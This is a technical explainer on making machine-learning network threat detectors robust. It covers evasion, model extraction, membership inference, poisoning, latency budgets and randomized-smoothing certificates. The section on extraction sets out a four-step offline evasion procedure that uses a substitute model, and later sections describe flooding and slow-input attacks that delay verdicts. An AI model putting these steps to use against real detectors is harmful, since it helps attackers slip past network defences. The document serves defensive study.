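# Certified robustness and secure hardware for real-time machine-learning threat detectors

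## Real-time threat detectors, the attacks on them and the hardware meant to protect them

A machine-learning threat detector is a program that has learned from past examples to label an input, such as a network connection, file, email or system log entry, as malicious or benign. A real-time detector must label each input within a deadline, often a few milliseconds, because a firewall may be holding up a connection, or a mail server a message, until it does.

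Two lines of work try to make such detectors dependable under attack. Certified robustness, a branch of machine-learning research, proves limits on what an attacker can do to a model's answers. Secure hardware protects code, data and cryptographic keys from people who control the machine that holds them. Neither can replace the other, because a proof about one model does not apply to a model swapped in for it, and secure hardware does not make a model harder to fool through its inputs.

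Many network detectors still match traffic against signatures, which are explicit descriptions of known attacks. A signature can match only what someone has already described, which is the main reason for wanting a learned model. In *ML Defender (aRGus NDR)*, Isidoro Román (2026) replayed traffic from a 2011 botnet (a network of hijacked computers) past Suricata, a widely used signature engine. Suricata raised no alert with 50,010 current rules loaded, while Isidoro Román's own detector, which combines a learned model with a few simple rules, caught all 646 malicious flows in the test set. This comparison overstates the case for machine learning, partly because maintainers retire signatures for threats that old. In addition, when Isidoro Román later checked the sensors against labelled records of the same botnet, the learned model's score averaged only 0.0745 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the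 simple rules made the detections.

### One flow from capture to action

When malware on an office laptop connects to its controller's server, the packets that the two machines exchange make up a flow. *FSNIC* (O'Cuill, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector designed for a network card with a programmable chip.

To save time, the card reads only each packet's header. Five header values (the two addresses, the two port numbers and the protocol) identify the packet's flow. With each packet, the card updates the flow's packet count in each direction, its total, shortest, longest and average packet length, and its counts of the flags that open, acknowledge, reset and close a connection. After eight packets, these statistics, packed into 77 bits, go to the model as the flow's features. The model is a small neural network with two hidden layers and a single output. Its result goes to a decision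 stage, which forwards, drops or marks the traffic, or passes it to the host computer. The card also stores the result, which is based only on those eight packets, and applies it to later packets of the same flow.

The window of eight packets was chosen for convenience in a prototype, but judging packets together did improve accuracy. On UNSW-NB15, a public collection of labelled traffic, a version that judged each packet alone was right 86.92% of the time, against 97.68% with the eight-packet window. These figures come from replayed traces and a simulated chip. The detector missed 1.49% of malicious cases on UNSW-NB15 and 7.14% on another collection, CICIDS2017.

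Isidoro Román's detector does the same job on an ordinary computer costing 150 to 200 dollars. It computes 28 features per flow and feeds them to random forests, models that combine the votes of many decision trees. Running a model on one input takes between 0.24 and 1.06 microseconds. When the detector finds an attack, another component tells the firewall to block the sender's address. Some of the malicious traffic has already gone through by then, whereas a card in the traffic's path can drop the packets itself.

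Designers of a threat detector must choose how much traffic it examines before it decides. *DeepWeave* (Saad, Bardhi and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that can use single packets, whole flows, or each packet together with the state of its flow so far. Judging a single packet allows an immediate verdict but misses any pattern that appears only across several packets. *A-THENA* (Panopoulos, Bartsioka and colleagues, 2026) compares a password-guessing attack that sends packets 0.01 seconds apart with an innocent session that has gaps of two seconds. The two look alike to a model that receives only the order of the packets. Timing distinguishes them, but the detector has to wait for enough packets to measure it, and the attack continues in the meantime.

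### What changes when the input is a stream

Live traffic has no end, so a detector cannot store it all for later analysis. Saad and colleagues instead update each flow's statistics as packets arrive. Other detectors keep a sliding window and discard whatever falls outside it. Isidoro Román's simple rules use a ten-second window, and one of them checks for contact with many different ports, with a threshold of ten. The connection that triggers this rule may differ from earlier ones only in its port number. Verdicts on a stream therefore depend on one another, and an attacker can influence one by sending other traffic beforehand. The standard robustness proofs concern a single input in isolation.

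Network traffic also changes over time. Bouke, Sayeed and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection*, replayed about 703,000 flows to a trained detector as if they were arriving live. Their detector, like most, scores each flow and flags those above a fixed threshold. The ranking largely held up, with a randomly chosen malicious flow outscoring a randomly chosen benign one about 85% of the time, but only 8% of malicious flows cleared the threshold. A new threshold might fix that. However, when Isidoro Román trained a detector on three days of CICIDS2017 and tested it on a fourth, whose attack types did not occur in the other three, no threshold gave both 99% precision (the share of alerts that are real attacks) and 95% recall (the share of attacks that cause an alert).

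Operators respond by retraining on fresh traffic, some of which attackers send. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) describes several large campaigns around 2016 in which attackers sent millions of emails to Gmail to corrupt what its spam filter learned. This kind of attack on training is called poisoning. After retraining, a proof about the old model does not apply to the new one.

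### Evasion, extraction and inference attacks

Evasion means changing a malicious input so that the detector classifies it as benign. An attacker might pad the laptop malware's short packets and add random pauses until the flow's statistics resemble those of a video call. The malware would still work, but more slowly. Evasion is harder in network security than in image recognition, where most of the research began, because the altered traffic must still obey the network's protocols and do its damage. Isidoro Román's threat model assumes that an attacker cannot imitate benign traffic on every monitored feature at once. This is probably true, but an evader only needs to change the features that move the flow across the model's decision boundary.

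Evasion in practice can be crude. NIST describes a study of a commercial phishing-page detector in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that the image model had marked as uncertain. They found 100 adversarial examples, which attackers had made by cropping, masking or blurring images rather than by using the optimization methods common in research.

Extraction means building a copy of the detector. A customer of an online malware scanner could submit thousands of files, record each verdict and train their own model on the results. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*, call the original the target model and the copy the substitute model, and use "fidelity" for how closely the two match. Attackers usually work in rounds, using earlier answers to choose more informative queries. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026)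 distinguishes extraction from stealing the model file, which requires access to the machine but no queries. The same work notes that a copy can have high fidelity even when the original is inaccurate. Such a copy is still useful to an evader, who wants to find the original's mistakes. Attackers can also copy a detector using side channels, which leak information through timing, memory access, power use or electromagnetic emissions rather than through the detector's answers.

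A copied model makes evasion much easier to prepare. Against the real detector, an attacker has to send one variant after another and see what happens. NIST puts the number of queries that recent methods need at typically under 1,000, which is not many, but a run of near-identical suspicious inputs is also something a defender can notice. With a substitute, the attacker does the work offline:

1. Collect verdicts from the target and train the substitute on them.
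2. Read the substitute's weights and, if it is a neural network, compute how each feature pushes the score up or down.
3. Alter the malicious input accordingly, as many times as necessary, until the substitute calls it benign.
4. Send only the finished version to the real detector.

The last step works often enough to matter because models trained for the same task tend to have overlapping decision boundaries. Researchers evaded the email protection of the security company Proofpoint by training a substitute model and using what they learned from it against the real system. NIST lists the case as a demonstration and knows of no resulting attack by criminals. Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, add that a copy can help an attacker recover training data. Attacks do not always reinforce each other, however, and planting a backdoor in a model can make it harder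 to copy.

Inference attacks reveal information about a model's training data. In membership inference, the attacker tries to determine whether a particular record was in the training set. Suppose a security firm trains its detector on traffic captured during break-ins at its clients. If someone submits a record of one break-in and the detector classifies it with unusually high confidence, that hints that the record was in the training set, and so that a particular company was both a client and a victim. One widely used version, which NIST describes, works because training lowers a model's error on its training records. The attacker measures the error on a candidate record and guesses "member" if it falls below a cutoff, such as the average error on training records. Other inference attacks reveal general properties of the training data, such as what share of it has some sensitive attribute.

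### Test results and certificates

Researchers usually measure a detector's resistance to evasion by attacking it and counting the successful attacks. A good result shows only that most of the attacks they tried failed, and such results have often proved unreliable. NIST cites one team that broke 13 published defences by designing attacks specifically for each one.

A certificate is a proved statement that no attack within stated limits can achieve a stated effect. For evasion, let f be the model, x an input and ε a limit on the size of a change. The certificate then states that

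f(x + δ) = f(x) for every change δ of size at most ε.

The certified radius at x is the largest ε for which the proof succeeds. Randomized smoothing, for example, obtains a radius by taking a vote of the model's predictions over many noisy copies of the input. *SoK* (2020), a survey of the field, treats attacks as giving an upper bound on robustness, since a better attack may exist, and proofs as giving a lower bound, since a proof method can fail on an input that is safe.

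Jung and Szyller (2026) explain in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* that a single counterexample inside a certified radius contradicts the certificate, whereas one more failure does not refute a test report that 90% of inputs survived an attack, because that figure already allows for failures. They also show how little an average reveals about the weakest inputs. Before training an image classifier with a standard defence, they put wrong labels on 1% of the training images, choosing images close to the model's decision boundary. A conventional attack succeeded on 36.82% of ordinary images. With the same limit on the size of the change, an attack on the planted images whose wrong labels the model had learned made it predict the true label for 91.10% of them. The second figure does not estimate everyday risk, because the planted images were selected for being fragile,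 although real attackers can also choose their inputs.

A certificate guarantees that the detector's verdict will stay the same under small changes to the input, even if the verdict is wrong. A malicious flow misclassified as benign can therefore have a large certified radius. The guarantee also covers only changes that are within ε by the chosen measure, and cropping a logo on a phishing page can be a huge change when measured pixel by pixel.

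In most of the literature, "certified robustness" means robustness to evasion, though a smaller body of work covers poisoning. Extending it to the other two attacks, extraction and inference, requires new mathematics. An attacker can copy a detector without changing any of its verdicts, and the copy improves with each answer even if every answer is correct and stable. A useful guarantee against extraction would therefore have to bound how much the answers reveal together. For inference attacks, a guarantee has to address whether the model would behave noticeably differently if one record had been missing from the training set. Differential privacy does this by setting a mathematical limit on how much one training record can change the output. NIST notes that the definition directly implies an upper bound on the success of membership inference, but gives no guarantee against extraction because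 it protects the training data, not the model.

### Protected hardware and the people it keeps out

Computers commonly encrypt data in storage and on the network but leave it readable in memory while a program is using it. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an association of hardware vendors, cloud providers and software developers, promotes trusted execution environments (TEEs) as the remedy. A TEE is a part of a processor that isolates code and data from the rest of the machine. The Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022) defines it as giving some assurance that unauthorized parties cannot view or alter the data in use, or alter the code. Those parties include the operating system, the administrators and the owner of the hardware. For a detector, this would protect the model's weights and the customers' traffic, and would stop an administrator from secretly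 replacing the program. Many TEEs can also produce attestation, which is signed evidence of which code is running and on what hardware. The stated aim is to make an attack by the machine's operator uneconomic, without promising absolute security. TEEs remain vulnerable to side-channel attacks and do not prevent someone from shutting the service down.

NIST's glossary entry *Hardware Security Module (HSM)* defines an HSM as a physical device that safeguards and manages cryptographic keys and performs cryptographic processing. It resists intrusion and shows when someone has tampered with it. The detector would normally run on other hardware, while the HSM holds related keys, such as the one that decrypts the model file or the one that signs a new version. A key that never leaves the device is hard to steal, though researchers have found side channels in HSMs too.

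An attacker's position determines what they can reach, and one person can hold several positions. For example, the machine's operator can usually also send queries like any customer.

| Attacker | What they control or see | Evasion | Copying the model | Training data | What a TEE changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote sender | The content, size and timing of their own traffic; whether it gets through | Yes | Slowly, by watching what gets blocked | Learns little, but can poison retraining | Nothing |
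| Customer with query access | Any input they choose, and the label or score that comes back | Can rehearse first | Yes, from the answers | Membership and general properties, from the answers | Nothing, since the answers leave the TEE by design |
| Machine's operator | Without a TEE: the model file, the memory, every input and verdict | Can alter verdicts or route traffic around the detector | Can take the file | Can read any records on the machine and run inference attacks with full knowledge of the model | Shields model and data in use and prevents code changes; the operator can still withhold traffic, stop the service or watch side channels |
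| Someone with physical access | Memory chips, internal connections, ports, power use | Can tamper with an unprotected machine | From memory or side channels | From memory or storage | Aims to stop memory-chip extraction, monitoring of internal connections and plug-in attack devices; leaves out long, invasive laboratory work on the chip |

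## Setting the time budget for a verdict

Designers find the deadline for a verdict by working backwards from when a block or an alert must take effect. They subtract the time needed to act on the verdict, the input's transit time and any time the detector spends collecting data. Calculating features, queueing and running the model must all fit in the remaining time.

Electrical substations are a convenient example because an industry standard sets the deadline. Their equipment exchanges GOOSE messages, which are short Ethernet messages that can trigger a circuit breaker to open. One urgent class of these messages must arrive within 3 milliseconds. *Evaluation of Real-Time Mitigation Techniques for Cyber Security in IEC 61850* (2025) reports that adding an authentication tag and delivering the message take well under 1 millisecond, which leaves about 2 milliseconds for security checks at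 the receiving device. The slowest method tested in the paper needed at most 0.88 milliseconds, so it fits within the remaining time.

Acting on a verdict can take longer than reaching it. In tests of *VPID* (2026), a detection and blocking system on a small two-core computer, detection took 65 milliseconds on average, and the full process, including rule checks and enforcement, took 280 milliseconds.

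Collecting data often takes longest of all. Alemayehu, Ghanem and colleagues (2026), in *A Deployment-Oriented and Resource-Efficient Hybrid Neural-Symbolic Framework for Explainable DDoS Detection*, split the delay between an attack's first packet and the first alert into three parts:

T_detect = T_export + T_fill + T_inference

T_export is the wait until a flow ends or times out and its record becomes available. T_fill is the time needed to gather enough records, and T_inference is the time needed to run the model. The detector reads 16 records at a time, so at 340 flows a second, T_fill is up to 47 milliseconds, while 99% of model runs finish within 6.8 milliseconds. If an attacker holds connections open for a long time, T_export exceeds both T_fill and T_inference.

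*CATO* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found an even larger gap when identifying smart-home devices from their traffic. A model that used the first ten packets of each connection took 7.9 seconds to identify a device. Nearly all of that time was spent waiting for packets, so a faster processor would have saved almost none of it. Using different features from only the first three packets cut the time to 0.1 seconds and slightly improved accuracy.

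### The time between packets

A detector that judges every packet has to keep up with the link. The smallest Ethernet frame is 64 bytes long, and each frame also needs an 8-byte preamble and a 12-byte gap. As *WHAT IS 10GBIT LINE RATE?* shows byte by byte, that makes 84 bytes, or 672 bits, per packet:

- At 10 Gbit/s: 672 / 10,000,000,000 = 67.2 nanoseconds per packet, or 14.88 million packets a second.
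- At 100 Gbit/s: 6.72 nanoseconds per packet, or 148.8 million packets a second.

A full-size frame takes up 1,538 bytes on the link, which leaves 1.23 microseconds per frame at 10 Gbit/s. Ordinary traffic mixes frame sizes, but an attacker can send only small frames, so designers plan for the smallest.

These figures limit throughput, the number of packets the detector handles per second, but not latency, the time from a packet's arrival to its verdict, because a chip can start on a new packet before it finishes the previous ones. The network-card detector of O'Cuill and colleagues has a latency of 6 nanoseconds but accepts a new input every 2 nanoseconds. They compare it with an earlier design that has a latency of 6,680 nanoseconds. That design would handle about 150,000 packets a second if it worked on one at a time, but it handles 1.9 million. The 6-nanosecond figure covers only the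 model's circuit, and a complete card might have to run at a lower clock speed.

Latency still matters when the device holds packets until it reaches a verdict, because it has to store them in the meantime. Holding all traffic for 5 milliseconds takes 6.25 megabytes of memory at 10 Gbit/s, which is easy to provide. A large switch carrying 4 Tbit/s would need 2.5 gigabytes, but the Tofino 1, a widely studied switch chip, has only about 15 megabytes of fast memory. A detector in such a switch must therefore decide within microseconds or let packets through while it decides.

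### How much time different detectors have

*FENIX* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds a reprogrammable chip beside a switch's main chip. The added chip runs a neural network in 1.2 microseconds, during which about 18 minimum-size packets can arrive on a 10 Gbit/s link. A comparison system that sends features to an ordinary processor needs 2.1 milliseconds for transmission and 1.5 milliseconds for the model, long enough for about 54,000 such packets to arrive. The added chip cannot process all of the switch's traffic, so it receives only a sample of the features, and accuracy fell by about 13% at the largest scale simulated. *Pegasus* (2025) needs no second chip because it turns a neural network into lookup tables, which switches already process at full speed. A larger model then does not reduce throughput, and the conversion lowers accuracy by about 1% on average.

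Detectors that classify flows have more time. *Deep Learning for Contextualized NetFlow-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), a survey, puts the usual limit for running the model at a few milliseconds per flow. Small models are far faster. *FlowXpert* (2025) reports an average of under 7 microseconds on a desktop processor. Bouke and colleagues' detectors took between 8.6 and 37.3 microseconds per flow on one core, including the time to calculate some features.

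When a detector on a laptop or phone scans a file, the user is usually waiting for it to open. A common rule of thumb in interface design is that people start to notice a delay at about 100 milliseconds. Reading a 100-megabyte file from storage at 2 gigabytes a second takes half of that before the model even starts, so file size can affect the delay more than the model's speed does.

For industrial control messages, the deadline can rule out the most accurate model. Moore (2026), in *Anomaly Detection in IEC-61850 GOOSE Networks*, tested five models against a limit of 4 milliseconds and scored them by F1, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1. A random forest had the best F1, 0.95, but took 21.8 milliseconds per message. A recurrent network, which reads messages in sequence, scored 0.87 and took 1.1 milliseconds. Much of the forest's delay probably came from its software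 library, which adds a large fixed delay to each call. Isidoro Román's random forests, written for speed, took about a microsecond. Moore doubts that a faster version would suit this task without further work, but the speed difference is large enough to make one worth testing before choosing a less accurate model.

A detector that only raises alerts does not delay the traffic it monitors. Alemayehu and colleagues' sensor reads a copy of an industrial plant's traffic, and they allow the model 50 milliseconds because the plant's supervisory systems check for updates only about once a second. Other alerting detectors are much slower. *Cross-Layer Intrusion Detection in 5G O-RAN* (2026) tests models that read mobile-network data in ten-second windows. The best model caught 79% of attacks in the first window and the rest within a minute. In *A First-Principles Evaluation of Graph-Based Network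 Intrusion Detection Systems*, Zhao and Hassan (2026) studied detectors that treat computers as points and their connections as lines. They replayed traffic through 18 combinations of detector and dataset, and none could raise alerts as events arrived. Shorter windows would bring alerts sooner, but changing the window's length also changed the detectors' average precision by 38% on average, so an operator who shortens the window has to test the detector again.

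| Use | What sets the limit | Time allowed | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packet decisions in a switch | Link speed and memory | Nanoseconds between packets, microseconds per verdict | 1.2 µs for the model (Gao and colleagues) |
| Blocking a flow | How much of an attack may get through | A few milliseconds | 8.6–37.3 µs (Bouke and colleagues); 65 ms (*VPID*) |
| Scanning a file on a device | A person waiting | About 100 ms | 50 ms to read 100 MB at 2 GB/s (calculated) |
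| Industrial control messages | The message standard | 3–4 ms | 1.1 ms and 21.8 ms (Moore) |
| Alerting after the fact | How soon someone can respond | Tens of milliseconds to minutes | 6.8 ms for 99% of model runs (Alemayehu and colleagues); 10–60 s (*Cross-Layer Intrusion Detection in 5G O-RAN*) |

### The example detector

The effects of queues, certificates and protected hardware are easier to compare on one detector. The following numbers are illustrative assumptions, not measurements of a real product:

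- The detector must deliver 10,000 flow verdicts a second.
- Each verdict is due within 5 milliseconds of the moment when the flow's features are ready.
- The model is small, and one forward pass (one run on one input) takes 20 microseconds on one processor core.

The rate is the minimum that Bouke and colleagues set for a useful monitoring device, and 20 microseconds is within the range they measured. The deadline is at the upper end of "a few milliseconds".

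| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average time between flows | 1 s / 10,000 | 100 µs |
| Load on one core | 10,000 × 20 µs per second | 20% |
| Most verdicts one core can deliver | 1 s / 20 µs | 50,000 a second |
| Forward passes that fit into one deadline | 5 ms / 20 µs | 250 |
| Forward passes available per flow on one core | 100 µs / 20 µs | 5 |

The last two rows differ by a factor of 50 because one is limited by latency and the other by throughput. A core with only one flow to classify could run the model 250 times before the deadline, but at 10,000 flows a second it can run the model only five times per flow. Running it 250 times for every flow would keep 50 cores fully busy. This matters for randomized smoothing, which needs many forward passes per verdict.

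### Batches, queues and the slowest verdicts

Each call to a model adds a fixed delay, whatever the model does. Alemayehu and colleagues found that on a workstation, a decision tree making at most five comparisons took about as long as a neural network, because the software's overhead took longer than either model's computation. Processing inputs in batches spreads this overhead across them, but the first input in a batch has to wait for the others.

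A batch of B inputs arriving at a rate of F per second takes B/F seconds to fill. *Detecting Zero-Day Attacks in Digital Substations via In-Context Learning* (2025) calculates the detector's delay as the preprocessing time plus the longer of the filling and processing times. Designers can use this formula to check whether a detector can keep up when it processes one batch while another fills. The delay for a single input can be longer, because the first to arrive waits for the batch to fill and then for the model to process it. In the example detector, a batch of 32 takes about 3.1 milliseconds to fill after the first flow arrives and 0.64 milliseconds to process if batching saves no time. The total of roughly 3.7 milliseconds meets the deadline. At night, with 1,000 flows a second, filling alone would take 31 milliseconds. Designers therefore set a time limit after which the model processes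 whatever has arrived.

Batching also affects published speeds. The average time per flow in a large batch can be far below the time to process one flow on its own, and Bouke and colleagues do not state whether they timed flows singly or in bulk.

Inputs also wait when they arrive faster than the model can take them. Little's law, a basic result of queueing theory, relates the average number of inputs in a system (L) to their arrival rate (λ) and the average time that each spends there (W):

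L = λ × W

If 10,000 flows arrive each second and each spends 5 milliseconds in the detector, the detector holds 50 flows on average. This relation, known as Little's law, holds for any pattern of arrivals as long as the backlog does not keep growing. An operator can use it to calculate the average delay from the average number of flows in the detector. At the same arrival rate, an average of 500 flows means an average delay of 50 milliseconds.

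How long inputs wait depends on how busy the core is. If flows arrive independently at random and each takes the same time s, the average wait is

ρ × s / (2 × (1 − ρ)),

where ρ is the share of time that the core is busy. At the example's 20% load, the wait is 2.5 microseconds. It rises to 90 microseconds at 90% load and 990 at 99%, and at 100% the queue grows without limit. Real traffic comes in bursts, which makes waits longer than the formula predicts. If the features of 300 flows become ready at the same moment, one core needs 6 milliseconds to judge them all, and the last 50 verdicts are late despite the low average load.

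Such cases don't show up in an average, so engineers also measure tail latency, the delay that only a small share of inputs exceeds. On the industrial gateway that Alemayehu and colleagues tested, the model took 2.9 milliseconds on average, but 5% of runs took longer than 5.1 milliseconds. With a 5-millisecond deadline, at least one verdict in 20 would be late, even though the average is well below the limit. The slowest of their 1,000 runs took 9.7 milliseconds, and a longer test might find a slower one. Guaranteeing that no verdict is ever late would require a proven upper bound on the running time.

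### When a verdict is late

A device in the traffic's path can let traffic that has no verdict yet pass (failing open) or block it (failing closed). Suricata's *Exception Policies* offer both options, for single packets or whole flows, when the engine runs out of memory or cannot follow a connection. Suricata fails closed by default in most of these cases when it is set up to block traffic. Blocking is a reasonable default for an office network but dangerous in a substation, where the blocked message may be an order to open a circuit breaker. Moore points out that one electrical fault can set off others and cause many devices to send messages at once. The load on the detector then peaks when the messages matter most.

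Gao and colleagues use a small decision tree in the switch to decide what to do with each packet until the neural network's result arrives. This is better than passing or blocking everything, but a certificate for the neural network does not cover the tree's decisions or traffic that a device lets through because the verdict was late. An attacker who can delay the verdict may therefore be able to get malicious traffic through without fooling the neural network.

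*Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveys ways of doing this with inputs that take unusually long to process. Some neural networks save time by stopping early on easy inputs, and an attacker can craft an input that forces them to run every layer. Such an input can be of ordinary size and may receive the correct label, so neither a limit on the number of requests nor a check on accuracy will reveal the attack. Whether the attack does harm depends on how much spare time the detector has. If an attacker tripled the example model's running time, one core would be 60% busy and most verdicts would still be on time. An increase of more than fivefold would make the queue grow without limit.

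Gu and colleagues favour a work budget, which caps how much work may enter a slow stage. For instance, a file scanner that unpacks archives should limit how much it unpacks, since a small archive can expand into gigabytes. Limiting only the number of alerts would save no time.

If a model does the same work for every input, as the example detector's is assumed to do, an attacker can delay its verdicts only by sending more traffic, but this need not take much bandwidth. Suppose the detector judges even single-packet flows, and an attacker adds 50,000 of them a second. With minimum-size packets, this takes about 34 Mbit/s, a third of one percent of a 10 Gbit/s link. One core then receives 60,000 flows a second but can judge only 50,000. The backlog passes 250 flows after about 25 milliseconds, and new verdicts miss the deadline after that.

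Capping the queue at 200 flows would limit each accepted flow's wait to about 4 milliseconds, but flows that arrived when the queue was full would again pass or be blocked without a verdict. Gao and colleagues' switch gives very fast flows a smaller chance of reaching the neural network, so they do not crowd out slower ones. This helps against a few heavy flows, but not against a flood of tiny ones. Spare cores would let the detector handle a larger flood, but certification, protected hardware and cryptographic key operations all need the same spare capacity.

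## Certifying that small changes to an input cannot alter the verdict

Randomized smoothing, the most widely applicable certification method, needs spare computing capacity because it replaces each verdict with a vote over many noisy copies of the input. A small change to the input barely changes the set of noisy copies, so it cannot change the vote by much. The proof uses only the votes, so it works for any kind of model.

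### From votes to a certified radius

The noise is Gaussian (a bell curve), with the same standard deviation σ for every feature. A is the label the model gives most often to the noisy copies, and p is the share of all possible noisy copies that it labels A. An attacker moves the input x by a distance r, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to its features.

The cloud of noisy copies moves with x, but the new cloud overlaps the old one, which limits how far A's share can fall. A result from statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, identifies the worst possible model. Its boundary between A and all other answers is flat and at right angles to the attacker's move. Write Φ(z) for the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ for the reverse calculation. The worst-case boundary then lies σΦ⁻¹(p) away from x. The move brings x closer to it by r, so A's share is still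 at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ).

A wins as long as this exceeds one half. It reaches one half when r equals

R = σΦ⁻¹(p),

which is the certified radius. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved this result in 2019.

Nobody can test every possible noisy copy, so the detector has to estimate p from a sample. Li (2026), in *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, uses 20 copies to pick the likely winner and 200 fresh ones to count its votes. The observed share could be high by luck, so the formula uses a lower confidence bound instead, roughly the smallest true share that is compatible with the count at 99.9% confidence. If all 200 votes agree, the bound is easy to work out. A true share of p would produce 200 matching votes with probability p²⁰⁰, and the bound is the value at which this equals 0.001:

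- p = 0.001^(1/200) = 0.966
- R = 0.25 × Φ⁻¹(0.966) = 0.25 × 1.825 = 0.456, for σ = 0.25

With 200 votes at this noise level, no model can get a certified radius above 0.456, however robust it is. The median radius was exactly 0.456 in three of Li's six combinations of model and dataset, so at least half of the certified inputs there had unanimous votes, and only the number of votes limited their radius. The ceiling rises to 0.62 with 1,000 unanimous votes and to 0.80 with 10,000, so taking fifty times as many votes less than doubles it.

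Adding more noise proportionally increases the largest radius that can be certified, but it makes inputs harder to recognize. For one of Li's models, raising the noise level σ from 0.25 to 1 roughly doubled the median radius, to 0.958, and lowered the accuracy of the vote from 82% to 78%.

### When the detector abstains

If the lower bound on p is not above one half, the detector abstains, giving no verdict. With 200 votes at 99.9% confidence, the winner needs at least 123, so the detector abstains if the vote is 115 to 85. Fewer than ten votes cannot produce a certificate at this confidence, even if they all agree.

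Operators need a rule for abstentions, just as they do for late verdicts, because the detector may abstain on an altered input even when the original verdict is certified. The certificate guarantees that A would still win a vote over all possible noisy copies, but near the edge of the radius A's share may be barely above one half, and a sample of 200 copies will then usually be too evenly split to give a verdict. In the example above, a change of 0.4 could cut A's share to 59%, and the detector would then abstain about three times in four. If the firewall passes traffic when the detector abstains, an attacker can get through without winning a vote. Blocking such traffic, or holding it for closer inspection, prevents this but inconveniences more legitimate users.

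### Why traffic and files need more than image methods

Researchers developed smoothing mainly for images, which have three properties that network traffic lacks: every feature is a brightness value on the same scale, an attacker can alter any feature, and the number of features is fixed.

A flow's features mix bytes, seconds, counts, flags and codes. On a scale from 0 to 1, flipping a flag is a change of 1, more than twice the ceiling of 0.456. Real senders can set many flags as they like, and a single flip takes them outside the certificate. Li nevertheless argues that the certificate is conservative for flags, since an attacker who stays within the radius cannot flip one. Codes are also a problem, because the distance between two codes depends on how someone happened to number them. In RT-IoT2022, a collection of traffic from smart devices, the three protocol codes are spaced 0.5 apart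 and the 66 codes for network services about 0.015 apart.

Attackers also control only some features. Li sorts them into three groups:

- Directly controlled features are ones the sender can set exactly, such as the destination port, the flags and the size of outgoing packets.
- Indirectly controlled features result from behaviour over time, such as the rate of the whole flow.
- Uncontrolled features depend on the other machine or the network, such as the number of bytes a server sends back.

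Noise on uncontrolled features can cause abstentions while guarding against changes that a remote attacker cannot make.

Finally, attackers can insert data, such as dummy packets. Suppose a flow has eight packets of 200 bytes each, and the attacker adds one of 1,400 bytes. The total rises from 1,600 to 3,000 bytes, the longest packet from 200 to 1,400 and the average from 200 to 333. For a model that reads packets in order, every later packet also moves by one place. Inserting the packet takes little effort but produces a large change by the usual measure of distance.

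### Different noise for different features

A natural response to mixed units is to give each feature its own amount of noise. Wang, Wang and colleagues, in *BARS*, a paper from 2023, learn these amounts by pushing the noisy copies towards the model's decision boundary. In the simpler of their two versions, feature i receives noise of strength wᵢ. Dividing every feature by its wᵢ turns this back into ordinary smoothing, so the proof still holds. A change δ is safe if

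√(Σ (δᵢ/wᵢ)²) ≤ Φ⁻¹(p),

and a change to feature i alone is safe up to wᵢΦ⁻¹(p).

Wang and colleagues tested this on three published detectors with 10,000 votes per input. Averaged over features and inputs, the radius was larger than with noise spread evenly across features in all ten traffic classes, by between 15% and almost 300%. This average can mislead because it also rises when a feature that the model ignores receives more noise. For one flooding attack, the average radius was 0.186, but it was only 0.052 for the size of the sender's first data window and 0.094 for the longest gap between its packets, the two features an attacker would choose.

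Part of the gain also concerns false alarms rather than evasion. One of the detectors, Kitsune, learns what normal traffic looks like and flags everything else. Wang and colleagues certify only the traffic that Kitsune accepts as normal, whereas evasion starts from a malicious input, which has no certificate here.

The second version of BARS replaces the bell curve with other noise shapes and reports even larger radii, but these are doubtful because its theorem compares the original input under one noise distribution with the altered input under a second distribution that depends on the attacker's change. A working detector has no information about that change and applies the same noise to every input. The simpler version avoids this problem because its two distributions are identical.

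The simpler version is also the safer choice because the second version's results depend on how Φ is computed. Wang and colleagues use an approximation of Φ to save time. On traffic that includes the Mirai botnet, the second version's average radius is 0.421 with the approximation but 0.164 with the exact function, compared with 0.195 for ordinary smoothing. With the exact function, the second version falls behind ordinary smoothing in six of the ten classes.

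*MARS* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) extends the approach by also using the gradient of the vote, meaning how quickly the winner's share changes as the input moves. This can certify a larger region than using the share alone. The paper reports larger average radii than BARS in all nine classes tested. The mean gain was 12%, but the median was 0.23%; one class, password guessing over SSH, gained 94%. The breakdown by feature may be more useful to an operator. One detector was most sensitive to the gaps between packets and least sensitive to the lengths of outgoing packets. A sender can easily add pauses, so the features with the least protection are among the easiest to change.

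### Noise only on what the attacker controls

Li instead adds noise only to directly controlled features. The detectors are two language models, Llama 3 and Qwen3, each with 8 billion parameters, which read a flow's features as text. The main measure is certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the detector labels correctly with a certified radius of at least a given size.

How a model is trained matters most. Models trained on clean traffic did poorly because small changes to the numbers in the text altered their answers. Li then added two noisy copies of every training example, which raised certified accuracy on the first two collections in the table to between 68% and 100%.

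| Traffic and model | Clean training | Noise on controlled features | Noise on all features |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS-2018, Llama 3 | 21% | 76% | 57% |
| CIC-IDS-2018, Qwen3 | 14% | 68% | 64% |
| HIKARI-2021, Llama 3 | 33% | 82% | 99% |
| HIKARI-2021, Qwen3 | 57% | 100% | 99% |
| RT-IoT2022, Llama 3 | not reported | 4% | 67% |
| RT-IoT2022, Qwen3 | not reported | 10% | 60% |

*Certified accuracy at a radius of 0.05, from Li. In the last two columns, the noise in training matches the noise in the vote.*

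Li's most striking comparison is 76% against 4% for Llama 3 on CIC-IDS-2018. The 4% comes from a model that was trained with noise on controlled features but tested with noise on all features, and that abstained on 68% of inputs. The last column of the table gives the fairer baseline. Against it, the lead on CIC-IDS-2018 shrinks to 19 and 4 percentage points, and on HIKARI-2021 the baseline is clearly better for Llama 3.

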